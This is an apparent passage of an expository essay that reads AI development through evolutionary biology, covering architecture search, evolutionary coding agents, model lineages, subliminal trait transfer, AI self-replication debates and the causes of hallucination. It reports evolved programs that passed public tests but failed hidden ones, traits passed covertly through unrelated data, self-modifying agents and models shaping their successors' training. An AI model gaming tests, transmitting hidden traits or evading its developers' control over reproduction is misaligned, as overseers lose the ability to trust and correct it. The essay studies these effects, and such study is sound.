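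However, these abilities came from training rather than selection. The researchers trained the large network, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, used the reproduced weights as the large network's new starting point, and repeated the process. This is Lamarckian, because the genome took in what the large network had learned. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that this would be very hard for animals, because something would have to work out which genetic changes would produce the learned changes in the brain. Shuvaev and colleagues say their method isn't meant as a detailed model of evolution. It shows that a small genome can hold such an ability, but not that selection would produce that genome.

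The built-in ability was also narrow. A network that started out able to read digits learned to sort pictures of clothing somewhat more slowly than one that started from random weights. But in a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, the first layers that the genome generated helped with a new task, reading house numbers.

### Where the comparison with natural selection fails

Architecture search is a form of selection even though people set its goal, just as pigeon breeding is. But people's choices belong in the explanation of the designs it produces. In 2018, Real and colleagues fixed the way the cells stack, the list of eight operations and the accuracy test, then enlarged the best designs by hand. AmoebaNet-A contains a convolution partly because someone put convolutions on the list.

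"Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers" (2017) describes a search designed to limit the researchers' influence. It started with networks that had one layer and no convolutions, and it allowed networks of any depth. The researchers still chose the possible mutations, selecting ones that resembled changes a human designer might make.

If the researchers have chosen the range of designs well, selection may add little. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with early stopping, which abandons weak candidates before they finish training. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on two standard tests, and a version in which the candidates shared weights did better still. ENAS uses reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that evolution is useless, and random search did worse than evolution in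 the 2018 comparison. But the result does give a reason to test any claim that a trait spread by selection by comparing the evolved designs with random ones from the same range, as Real and colleagues did with the connections into the output.

Some architecture searches have no selection among networks at all. *DARTS* (2018) presents a method that puts all the candidate operations into one large network and mixes their outputs. Each operation o has an adjustable score αₒ, and its share of the mixture is

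exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α)

where the sum runs over all the candidates for that place in the network. Three operations with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Gradient descent adjusts the scores and the network's weights in turn, using separate sets of data, as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains. At the end, the operation with the largest share stays in the design and the others go.

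In DARTS, the operations compete, but none of them leaves copies, and the network has no ancestors. The final design is better explained by how the large network developed, including how the scores changed during the search. Whether a design produced by architecture search has an evolutionary history therefore depends on the method.

### When a language model proposes the changes

In regularised evolution, mutations are random and only selection favours accuracy. Many newer systems use a language model to write the changes. One is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model modifies some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that only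 correct, highly ranked programs re-enter the database.

A language model can find a fault in a program and propose a repair. This makes the variation directed, unlike biological mutations, which don't arise because an animal needs them. In the Price equation, some of the improvement then appears in the transmission term rather than the selection term, because the modified programs can be better on average than their parents before selection acts. An investigator can therefore no longer assume that a useful feature is present because selection eliminated many useless alternatives.

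People also stay involved in an evolutionary search after it starts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and scientists working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions, and that the goal of the search changed as they saw the results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, which are language-model systems that write and edit software. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an agent from an archive modifies its own code, and the resulting agent may join the archive and become a parent. An agent can thus inherit a better way of making changes. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems called Hyperagents relax some of the limits by making the procedure for modifying agents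 editable too.

Another variant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses the agents' family tree to guide its search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, explains that the machine's measure applies to a clade, which is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley, who supplied three of Tinbergen's questions, introduced the term. An agent's place in the tree therefore affects how the search continues, whereas in regularised evolution the log is only a record.

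In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 121 searches by four systems of this kind. Each search had 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically six steps from the starting program in mathematical tasks and four in programming contests. Most of the other rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. The most common edits adjusted numbers in the program, but edits that changed its structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside code were more likely to raise the score.

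The score could also be misleading, because programs that improved on the public tests in the programming contests did not always improve on the hidden ones. On one problem, the winner from one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while the winner from another lost 1,610 despite a better public score. These programs had spread because they passed the public tests, although passing those tests was not quite the goal of the contest.

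Another finding makes the log a less reliable guide to ancestry. About 30 per cent of the lines of code added during the searches were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted earlier. Some may be stock lines that any programmer would write. A biologist who finds the same unusual trait in two related species will often suspect that both inherited it, but that inference is unsafe when a language model can write the same line twice. The model may also have learned the line from a program in its training text, in which case the log of parents and children records where the line entered the search but not where it came from.

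## Tracing a behaviour through earlier models

Developers usually build on earlier AI models, but most models do not come from an automatic search, so no log lists their ancestors. To find the evolutionary history of a model's behaviour, an investigator has to reconstruct the model lineage, the chain of earlier models that supplied its weights, outputs, data or design.

### What passes down each route

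| Route | What the new model receives |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the parent's weights, which further training then adjusts |
| Merging | A blend of the weights of two or more parents |
| Distillation | The parent's behaviour, as far as its outputs reveal it |
| Reused data | Whatever the data teach, including the habits of any models that wrote some of it |
| Reused design | An architecture or training recipe, but nothing that the earlier model learned |

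Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. It passes on the most behaviour, because what the parent learned tends to last unless the new training works against it. Some developers keep the parent's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside them. Merging usually takes a weighted average of the parents' weights, so these need to have matching shapes. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", and the two can have completely different designs.

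A model can inherit behaviours by several routes at once. For example, a company might fine-tune an open model on answers from a competitor's model, and then use the same answers to train a new model with a different design.

### Common descent, common data or similar pressures

Suppose two chatbots from different companies both begin their answers by praising the question. They may descend from one model that did this, they may have learned it from the same text, or each company may have rewarded it independently.

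Biologists face a similar problem. They call a trait homologous in two species if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if each line acquired it separately. People and chimpanzees cannot make vitamin C because they inherited the same broken gene. Guinea pigs cannot make it either, but their copy of the gene broke independently and in a different way. Shared arbitrary details like this are good evidence of common descent, since there is no reason to expect two lines to acquire the same damage separately.

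Shared training data fits neither category well. Flamingos and salmon are both pink largely because of pigments in their food, so diet explains the resemblance better than ancestry does. If training counts as a model's lifetime, two models that learned a habit from the same text are alike because of their development.

Different comparisons test the three explanations:

| Suspected cause | What to compare | What to expect |
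|---|---|---|
| Common descent | The shared ancestor and its other descendants | The ancestor already has the habit, and so do relatives whose later training left it alone |
| Common data | Unrelated models trained with and without the data | The habit appears only with the data |
| Similar pressures | Unrelated models with different data but similar rewards | The habit appears wherever developers rewarded it, though its details may differ |

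With open models, a researcher can also train each of two base models on each of two datasets. A habit that appears with only one base model, whichever dataset is used, was probably inherited from that model. If it appears with only one dataset, whichever base model is used, it probably came from the data. A habit that appears in only one of the four combinations depends on both the base model and the dataset.

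A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared success, because models can reach a correct answer independently in many ways. A shared mechanism is limited evidence of copying, because models can also develop one independently. Different companies trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama, but both models represent position in a line of text as a point on a helix, perhaps because this is a good solution to a common problem.

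### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public store of models. Developers who upload a model there can name the one they started from, which let the researchers link parent models to their children. One of the resulting family trees begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members in five generations. Some lines in other trees run to nearly 40 generations.

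The researchers treated each model's labels, such as its task, licence and languages, as its DNA. They measured how much two models' labels overlapped, giving more weight to rare terms. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, as one would expect. But models with the same parent were more like each other than like the parent.

Random changes would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose each child changes a certain label with probability m, and always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − m, while two siblings match with probability (1 − m)² + m², because they match if neither changes or if both do. Siblings are more alike than parent and child only when m is more than ½, which means that most of a parent's children have to change in the same direction. If m is 0.8, for example, siblings match 68 per cent of the time, and parent and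 child 20 per cent. Laufer and colleagues also conclude that the mutations are fast and directed.

Some of the effect could come from the labels themselves, because fine-tuned siblings share a label that names their parent, and the parent lacks that label. More importantly, the study shows that models in a family have similar descriptions, but it does not establish whether a behaviour such as praising the question runs in families. The trees also contain only the relationships that developers reported, so two sizes of the same company's Qwen model, for example, count as unrelated.

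### Reconstructing relationships from outputs

When nobody has recorded a model's ancestry, its outputs may give some clues. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) borrowed a method that geneticists use to compare populations, treating the opening of a passage as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene. They gave each model the openings of 128 passages and asked it to continue each one 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently.

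The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² · Σ P₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of each continuation in the two models, and the sums run over all the continuations of all the openings. The distance between the models is −log S. Suppose that there is one opening, that one model continues it with "then" three times in four and "when" once in four, and that the other does the reverse. The top line is 0.375 and the bottom line 0.625, so S is 0.6 and the distance is about 0.51. Two models with identical shares have a distance of zero. A standard program then turns the table of distances into a tree.

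Yax and colleagues tested this on models descended from Mistral 7B whose ancestry their developers had disclosed. The method recovered the true branching from five of the latest descendants. When the openings came from computer code instead of mathematics, the branching was still right, but the program put the root in the wrong place. The method also mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models into their known families.

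OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW are exceptions. They come from different developers but ended up close together, and Yax and colleagues point out that their makers had trained them on versions of the same collection of web pages. Distance also predicted about half the variation in models' benchmark scores, even for families that the researchers had left out when fitting the prediction. Similar outputs can therefore reflect shared ancestry, shared data or similar ability. The method is good for finding candidates for common descent, which an investigator can then test with the comparisons above.

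### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025, makes descent and data even harder to separate. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student never received the instruction about owls, but it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models.

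A simplified calculation shows why a shared start should help. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On the training prompts, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student learns by gradient descent on the squared difference, its first step is

ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by Δ shows how far it points towards the teacher. The result is η|JΔ|², which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, and any movement may bring some of the teacher's other traits with it. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. It does not guarantee that any particular trait will pass on, and it no longer holds if the student starts from unrelated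 weights.

The owl-loving teacher, however, had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used to train the students, the students acquired almost none of the preference. They argue that the effect does not transfer between different models because those models represent the same concept differently.

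Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubted that the effect was robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, they attributed it to LoRA, a common kind of adapter whose "rank" limits how many independent ways it can change the model. In their experiments the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers with the standing instructions used in training, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model.

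Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the pattern across ranks to a choice of learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but the lowest ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the preference transferred best at the lowest ranks. After training on about 26,000 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 examples, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues chose the rates that gave the strongest effect, so their figures show how strong the effect can be more than how strong it usually is.

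The requirement for a shared start has also weakened. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia research models that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They measured how much the number lists raised the probability that a student would name the target animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
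|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

So a trait can pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly than between related ones. In another family of models, however, sharing the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing the training text. Pairs from the same model also had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its number lists. Tang and colleagues report that their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the students' command of language.

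An investigator therefore cannot rule out a dataset as the source of a habit because the habit never appears in it. The investigator also needs to know which model wrote the data and whether that model is related to the student. Published ancestries need checking too, since Tang and colleagues found that some models released as having different starting weights actually had the same ones.

### How an early choice can limit later models

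A trait can also be common because some earlier choice made the alternatives harder to pursue. Rahwan and colleagues mentioned this kind of path dependence in 2019, and Sara Hooker documented a case in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the ideas behind today's image-recognition networks. But neural networks need huge numbers of simple calculations that can run side by side. Ordinary processors were poor at this, while graphics processors, developed for video games, were good at it. Hooker compares a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats with one a year later that needed two such cores and four graphics processors.

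Manufacturers then designed chips for the multiplications that these networks use, which made unusual network designs slower by comparison. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which need operations that the new chips handle badly. Her account explains why so many models have similar designs without assuming that those designs are the best possible. It doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on different chips, because nobody can rerun the history. It also explains models' designs better than it explains their behaviour. To explain a chatbot's habit this way, an investigator would have to show that the design makes the habit more likely, for instance by training a different design on the same data.

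### What markets and benchmarks select

In Laufer and colleagues' family trees of models, about 15 per cent of child models have a different licence from their parent, and most of these changes are from restrictive commercial licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires developers to pass its terms on, but those who replace it most often choose a licence with no such condition. The researchers suggest that market pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

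That may be true, but in the Price equation a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. Selection for permissive licences would mean that permissively licensed models have more children than similar models with restrictive licences. Laufer and colleagues' published records could help to test this.

The 
measure of success also matters, because many people can use a model that few developers build on. On Hugging Face, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most models derived directly from it, while the most downloaded model detects explicit images.

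A behaviour can also spread along with something else that developers wanted, as useless changes do in architecture search. Someone who picks a parent model for its score on a mathematics benchmark also copies its tone and its mistakes. Suppose models that praise the user's question have 40 descendants on average and other models have ten. Praise may have caused the difference, but if the models that praise also score better at mathematics, it may only have been copied along with that ability. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare models of similar size, licence and scores that differ in how much they praise. Where records of developers' reasons exist, they are more direct evidence. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update because of the flattery, so in that case it was selecting against the behaviour itself.

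### Where the family tree breaks down

A family tree assumes that each line has one parent and that lines never rejoin. Merging models breaks this assumption, so Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of their similarity analysis. Distillation and shared data also break it, but less visibly. Biology has methods for ancestry that doesn't form a tree, because bacteria also acquire genes from unrelated lines. But the program that Yax and colleagues used will draw a tree from any table of distances, even if the models' real history is a network.

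Tree-drawing programs also assume that ancestors are extinct. Mistral 7B still exists alongside its descendants, so these programs place it at the tip of a branch when it belongs at a fork. Having the ancestor available helps investigators because they can test it for the behaviour.

Designers' foresight also weakens the comparison, because a team can copy a competitor's method before anyone knows whether it works. Few firms train the largest models, so one team's taste can spread a trait across much of the field. The fact that a trait is common is therefore poor evidence that it was useful, much as in small animal populations, where traits can spread by genetic drift.

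### Whether AI systems can evolve

Open models already evolve in a minimal sense under Lewontin's conditions, because they differ, fine-tuned copies resemble their parents in what they have learned, and some models are copied far more often than others. Biologists now debate what would follow if people stopped controlling the copying.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), argue that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, a commentary on their paper, says that a language model might identify the abilities it needs to replicate, then find code that provides them, much as bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from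 other lineages. According to the commentary, Müller and colleagues accept that systems under breeder-like control are less likely to be catastrophic.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry published a reply titled *Domesticated, not feral* in July 2026. He and Simon Friederich had argued in 2024 that people with foresight can select for docility, as they have in dogs, so competition between AI systems need not make them selfish. They agreed that systems that reproduced without supervision could be dangerous.

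Both sides think the danger depends on who controls reproduction, so they are closer than their titles suggest. Today's model families fit the breeder scenario much better, because a developer has to choose a parent model, pay for the training and upload the result. Evidence for the ecosystem scenario would be a population of systems in which some variants became common because they were better at getting copied, whether or not anyone wanted them.

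Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, raise the more speculative possibility that people and AI might become so dependent on each other that they evolve as one unit. The precedent is the complex cell, which arose when one microbe came to live inside another. A press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft lists social influence, feedback loops and growing dependence as early signs. But selection can act on the cell and the captured microbe as a pair because the microbe's descendants now reproduce only along with the cell, not just because the two depend on each other. People and AI models still reproduce separately, since people have children without copying a model and companies copy models whether or not their users have children.

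### Models that help to build their successors

Models now also help make later models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided. It reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's production codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* questions whether the report is marketing. Share of code is also a poor measure of influence on the next model, because much of a company's code may have nothing to do with training, and a few lines that define a reward can matter more than thousands that display a web page.

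The model's contribution determines whether this is reciprocal causation, as with the peahen's preference and the peacock's tail. A model that only writes code to an engineer's specification may speed up the work without affecting what its successor is like, but one that writes training examples or scores answers can shape its successor's habits with its own. Suppose each model scores the answers in its successor's training and gives the highest scores to those 10 per cent longer than its own. If each successor learns to write answers of that length, they will be about 61 per cent longer after five generations, although nobody asked for long answers. That would be reciprocal causation in the biologists' sense, because a habit that one model acquired in training would alter the pressures on the next.

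Anthropic's figure does not show that anything like this has happened. To find out, a developer could train a successor twice from the same checkpoint, once with the previous model scoring the answers and once with an unrelated model. If the two versions differed in the habit and each resembled the model that scored it, the previous model would be part of the explanation.

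## Explaining false answers with all four questions

Language models sometimes state a falsehood confidently when they could have said they didn't know. Researchers usually call this hallucination. It is a good test of the four questions because separate teams have studied its mechanism, its development and the incentives behind it.

### A definition that a test can use

Adam Kalai, a co-author of two papers discussed below, defined a hallucination in a March 2026 MIT lecture as false information that a language model outputs, according to Horokh and Rizzo's lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026). This category is too broad to explain as a whole because it includes an error copied from a website, a villain's lie in a story the user asked for, and a slip in arithmetic, which have little in common.

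A narrower definition has four conditions. The question has one answer that someone can check, that answer is a fact the model would have to recall, the prompt allows the model to decline, and the model gives a specific wrong answer without hedging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example that meets all four. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

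The last condition excludes mistakes that probably have another cause. In ten trials, the same model answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as a few tokens instead of as letters. A related model that spells the word out before answering counts the letters reliably, but spelling would not help anyone work out Kalai's birthday.

The definition also needs a standard of truth from outside the training text. *Innovation* (2026), a paper on the theory of hallucination, points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no such standard, because it treats as fact whatever belongs to the source of the documents. Under this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states a truth that Wikipedia lacks.

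Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, measures something close to the narrow definition. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In the version launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent.

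A model can get a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly, because it can decline nearly all the questions it would get wrong. In September, on an easier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 per cent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Familiar names and the tendency to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the line-break study, again using attribution graphs. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

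A group of features that the researchers call "can't answer" makes the apology more likely. Features that are active in any chat with a user switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activity, and they seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate others for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku says "Basketball".

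On this account, a false answer can occur when a name is familiar enough to stop the model from declining but the model can't retrieve the fact. Lindsey and colleagues found one natural example when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named the paper that introduced AlexNet, which Karpathy did not write. The features for known people and answers were active, though less than for Jordan. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, Haiku declined to answer.

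They then changed the features directly:

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Batson's papers | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer, with a stronger effect at higher settings |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
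| Karpathy's papers | Suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines |
| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |

The first four results support the account and the last does not. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. So the Karpathy case shows that familiarity can lead to a false answer, but not how many false answers happen this way. To find out, researchers could collect several hundred false answers and several hundred refusals about equally obscure facts, and check whether the features for known names were more active before the false answers.

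Earlier work by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Do I Know This Entity?*, supports the general idea. They found patterns of activity that distinguish people and films a model recognises from those it doesn't. Changing these patterns affected whether the model declined to answer. It also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about a person to the end of the prompt, so recognition may also affect recall.

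### How recall and false answers develop together

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked false answers over the course of training. They trained small language models, with about 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer, none of which could be worked out from another. The team tested the models on new wordings to distinguish knowledge from memorised sentences.

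The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each answer was overall. If 5 per cent of the people came from Shanghai, a model in this phase would give everyone a 5 per cent chance of coming from Shanghai. Performance then stayed flat for a time almost proportional to the number of people. Finally, the models began to learn where each person came from.

During the flat period, the models were forming the attention circuits that recall facts from a name. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by saving one model's attention patterns at various points in training and imposing them on a new model as it trained. When the patterns came from after the first model's flat period, the new model had no flat period.

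Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who did not appear in the training data. The best response would be to fall back on the overall frequencies of the answers, but the models put too much probability on particular wrong answers. This began just as they started to recall true facts about other people. They were still less confident about new people than about those they had seen, so they retained some information about which names were new. The researchers suggest that the false answers may be a counterpart of accurate recall. One possible reason is that a circuit that looks up a name will return something even when nothing is stored under it.

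However, these models had no way to decline, since every biography stated every attribute. The study can explain where an overconfident guess comes from, but it takes evidence about post-training to explain why a chat model offers the guess when it could say that it doesn't know.

Lindsey and colleagues say that post-training teaches models to avoid guessing in chats. To illustrate this, they gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, and it continued with pickleball. But they used the same finished model with and without the chat format, so the contrast shows only that the format matters. Showing what post-training changed would require a checkpoint from before post-training. Ferrando and colleagues found their recognition patterns with a tool trained on the base model, before chat training, and the same patterns affected refusals in the chat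 model, so chat training had apparently put an existing mechanism to a new use.

Post-training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time, for example, when it gives an answer a 70 per cent chance of being correct. OpenAI's graphs, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The questions offered only four options and no chance to decline, so the graphs don't show whether GPT-4 also invented more facts.

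Teaching the model the missing facts later worked badly as a remedy in the biography experiments. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial loss. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the layers that store the facts.

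### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues make two arguments, one about pretraining and one about scoring. The first shows that a model would produce errors even if its training text contained none. It compares writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid:

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error.
- err_IIV is the model's failure rate as a judge ("IIV" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). Half the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The model counts as judging a statement valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
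- |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors.
- δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements above that threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, so the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model classifies every date as invalid and so misclassifies the valid half of the test. The formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7 per cent, as the lowest possible error rate. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

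A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

The same reasoning suggests how often a pretrained model will be wrong about facts that follow no pattern. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once gives an estimate of how much the training text missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

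Their full theorem subtracts several corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the 20 per cent figure is a good approximation only for very large datasets.

Pretraining reinforces good predictions of text, and the false birthdays are a by-product, like the spandrels of St Mark's. So although the paper's title includes the word "why", this first argument is not about function in the biologists' sense. If training is a network's lifetime, the argument belongs under development.

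### What guessing earns

The second argument is that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs k points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

Declining earns 0. For an answer with a 20 per cent chance of being right, the scores are:

| Points lost for an error | Average score for answering | Chance of being right needed to make answering worthwhile |
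|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Any chance at all |
| 1 | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | Over 50% |
| 3 | 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2 | Over 75% |
| 9 | 0.2 − 7.2 = −7.0 | Over 90% |

If errors cost nothing, even a wild guess beats declining. Kalai and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to charge t/(1 − t) points for an error. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3.)

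"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten well-known benchmarks. Nine mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains some false claims.

The ranking of current models depends on the scoring rule. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, so a company that looked only at accuracy would prefer it. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 54 to Fable's 46. These figures imply that Fable answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, while Carbon got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

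Whether this incentive explains the behaviour depends on what developers did. If they rewarded right answers in post-training and didn't penalize wrong ones, training reinforced guessing, and the explanation is developmental. If they compared finished versions and released the most accurate one, guessing helped that version get chosen, and the explanation concerns function. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but they don't document either practice at any company.

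The differences between models also suggest that the incentive alone is not enough to explain false answers. In May 2026, the website CodingFleet compiled results from the earlier version of AA-Omniscience. It lists hallucination rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all see the same public leaderboards, so something else must account for the differences. Perhaps the companies weighted accuracy differently, or used different training to teach their models when to decline to answer.

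Kalai and colleagues say false answers are inevitable only for pretrained models, since a system could answer from a fixed database and decline everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, adds that greater accuracy alone cannot solve the problem because some questions have no available answer. Giving a model a search engine helps, but right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when the search fails.

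The theory also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout, and it has no category for a hedged answer. The title of the version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), states the scoring argument. Developers can act on this argument more than on the others, though the evidence that it explains false answers from past models is still indirect.

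### Whether benchmarks passed the habit on

In a historical explanation, guessing can pass from one generation of models to the next only through something the new model gets from the old one, such as its weights or outputs. Accuracy-only benchmarks can influence which model a company builds on, but they don't transmit guessing themselves.

The evidence for this explanation is thin because none of these studies traces false answers through a family of models. Net scores have improved, but they don't show what one model inherited from another. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, but Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 20. By September, GPT-6 Astra, from the same company, scored 44. Astra may have scored higher simply because it knew more or declined to answer more often.

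Another, simpler explanation for why overconfident guessing keeps returning is that many facts appear only once in ordinary pretraining text, so the habit can arise anew in each model trained on it. Stickleback populations likewise lost the pelvic girdle repeatedly because of how the fish develop.

An experiment could test whether selecting models by their benchmark scores can increase guessing over successive generations. A researcher would train several variants of one model, build the next generation from the most accurate, and repeat this for several generations. In a second line, the researcher would subtract three points for each error when choosing the parent, and in a third would choose the parent at random. If guessing increased only in the first line, selection for accuracy alone could produce the trend. To find out whether it did in the industry, an investigator would need companies'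 records of which versions they kept and why.

### The four answers together

| Question | Best current answer | Remedy it suggests | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
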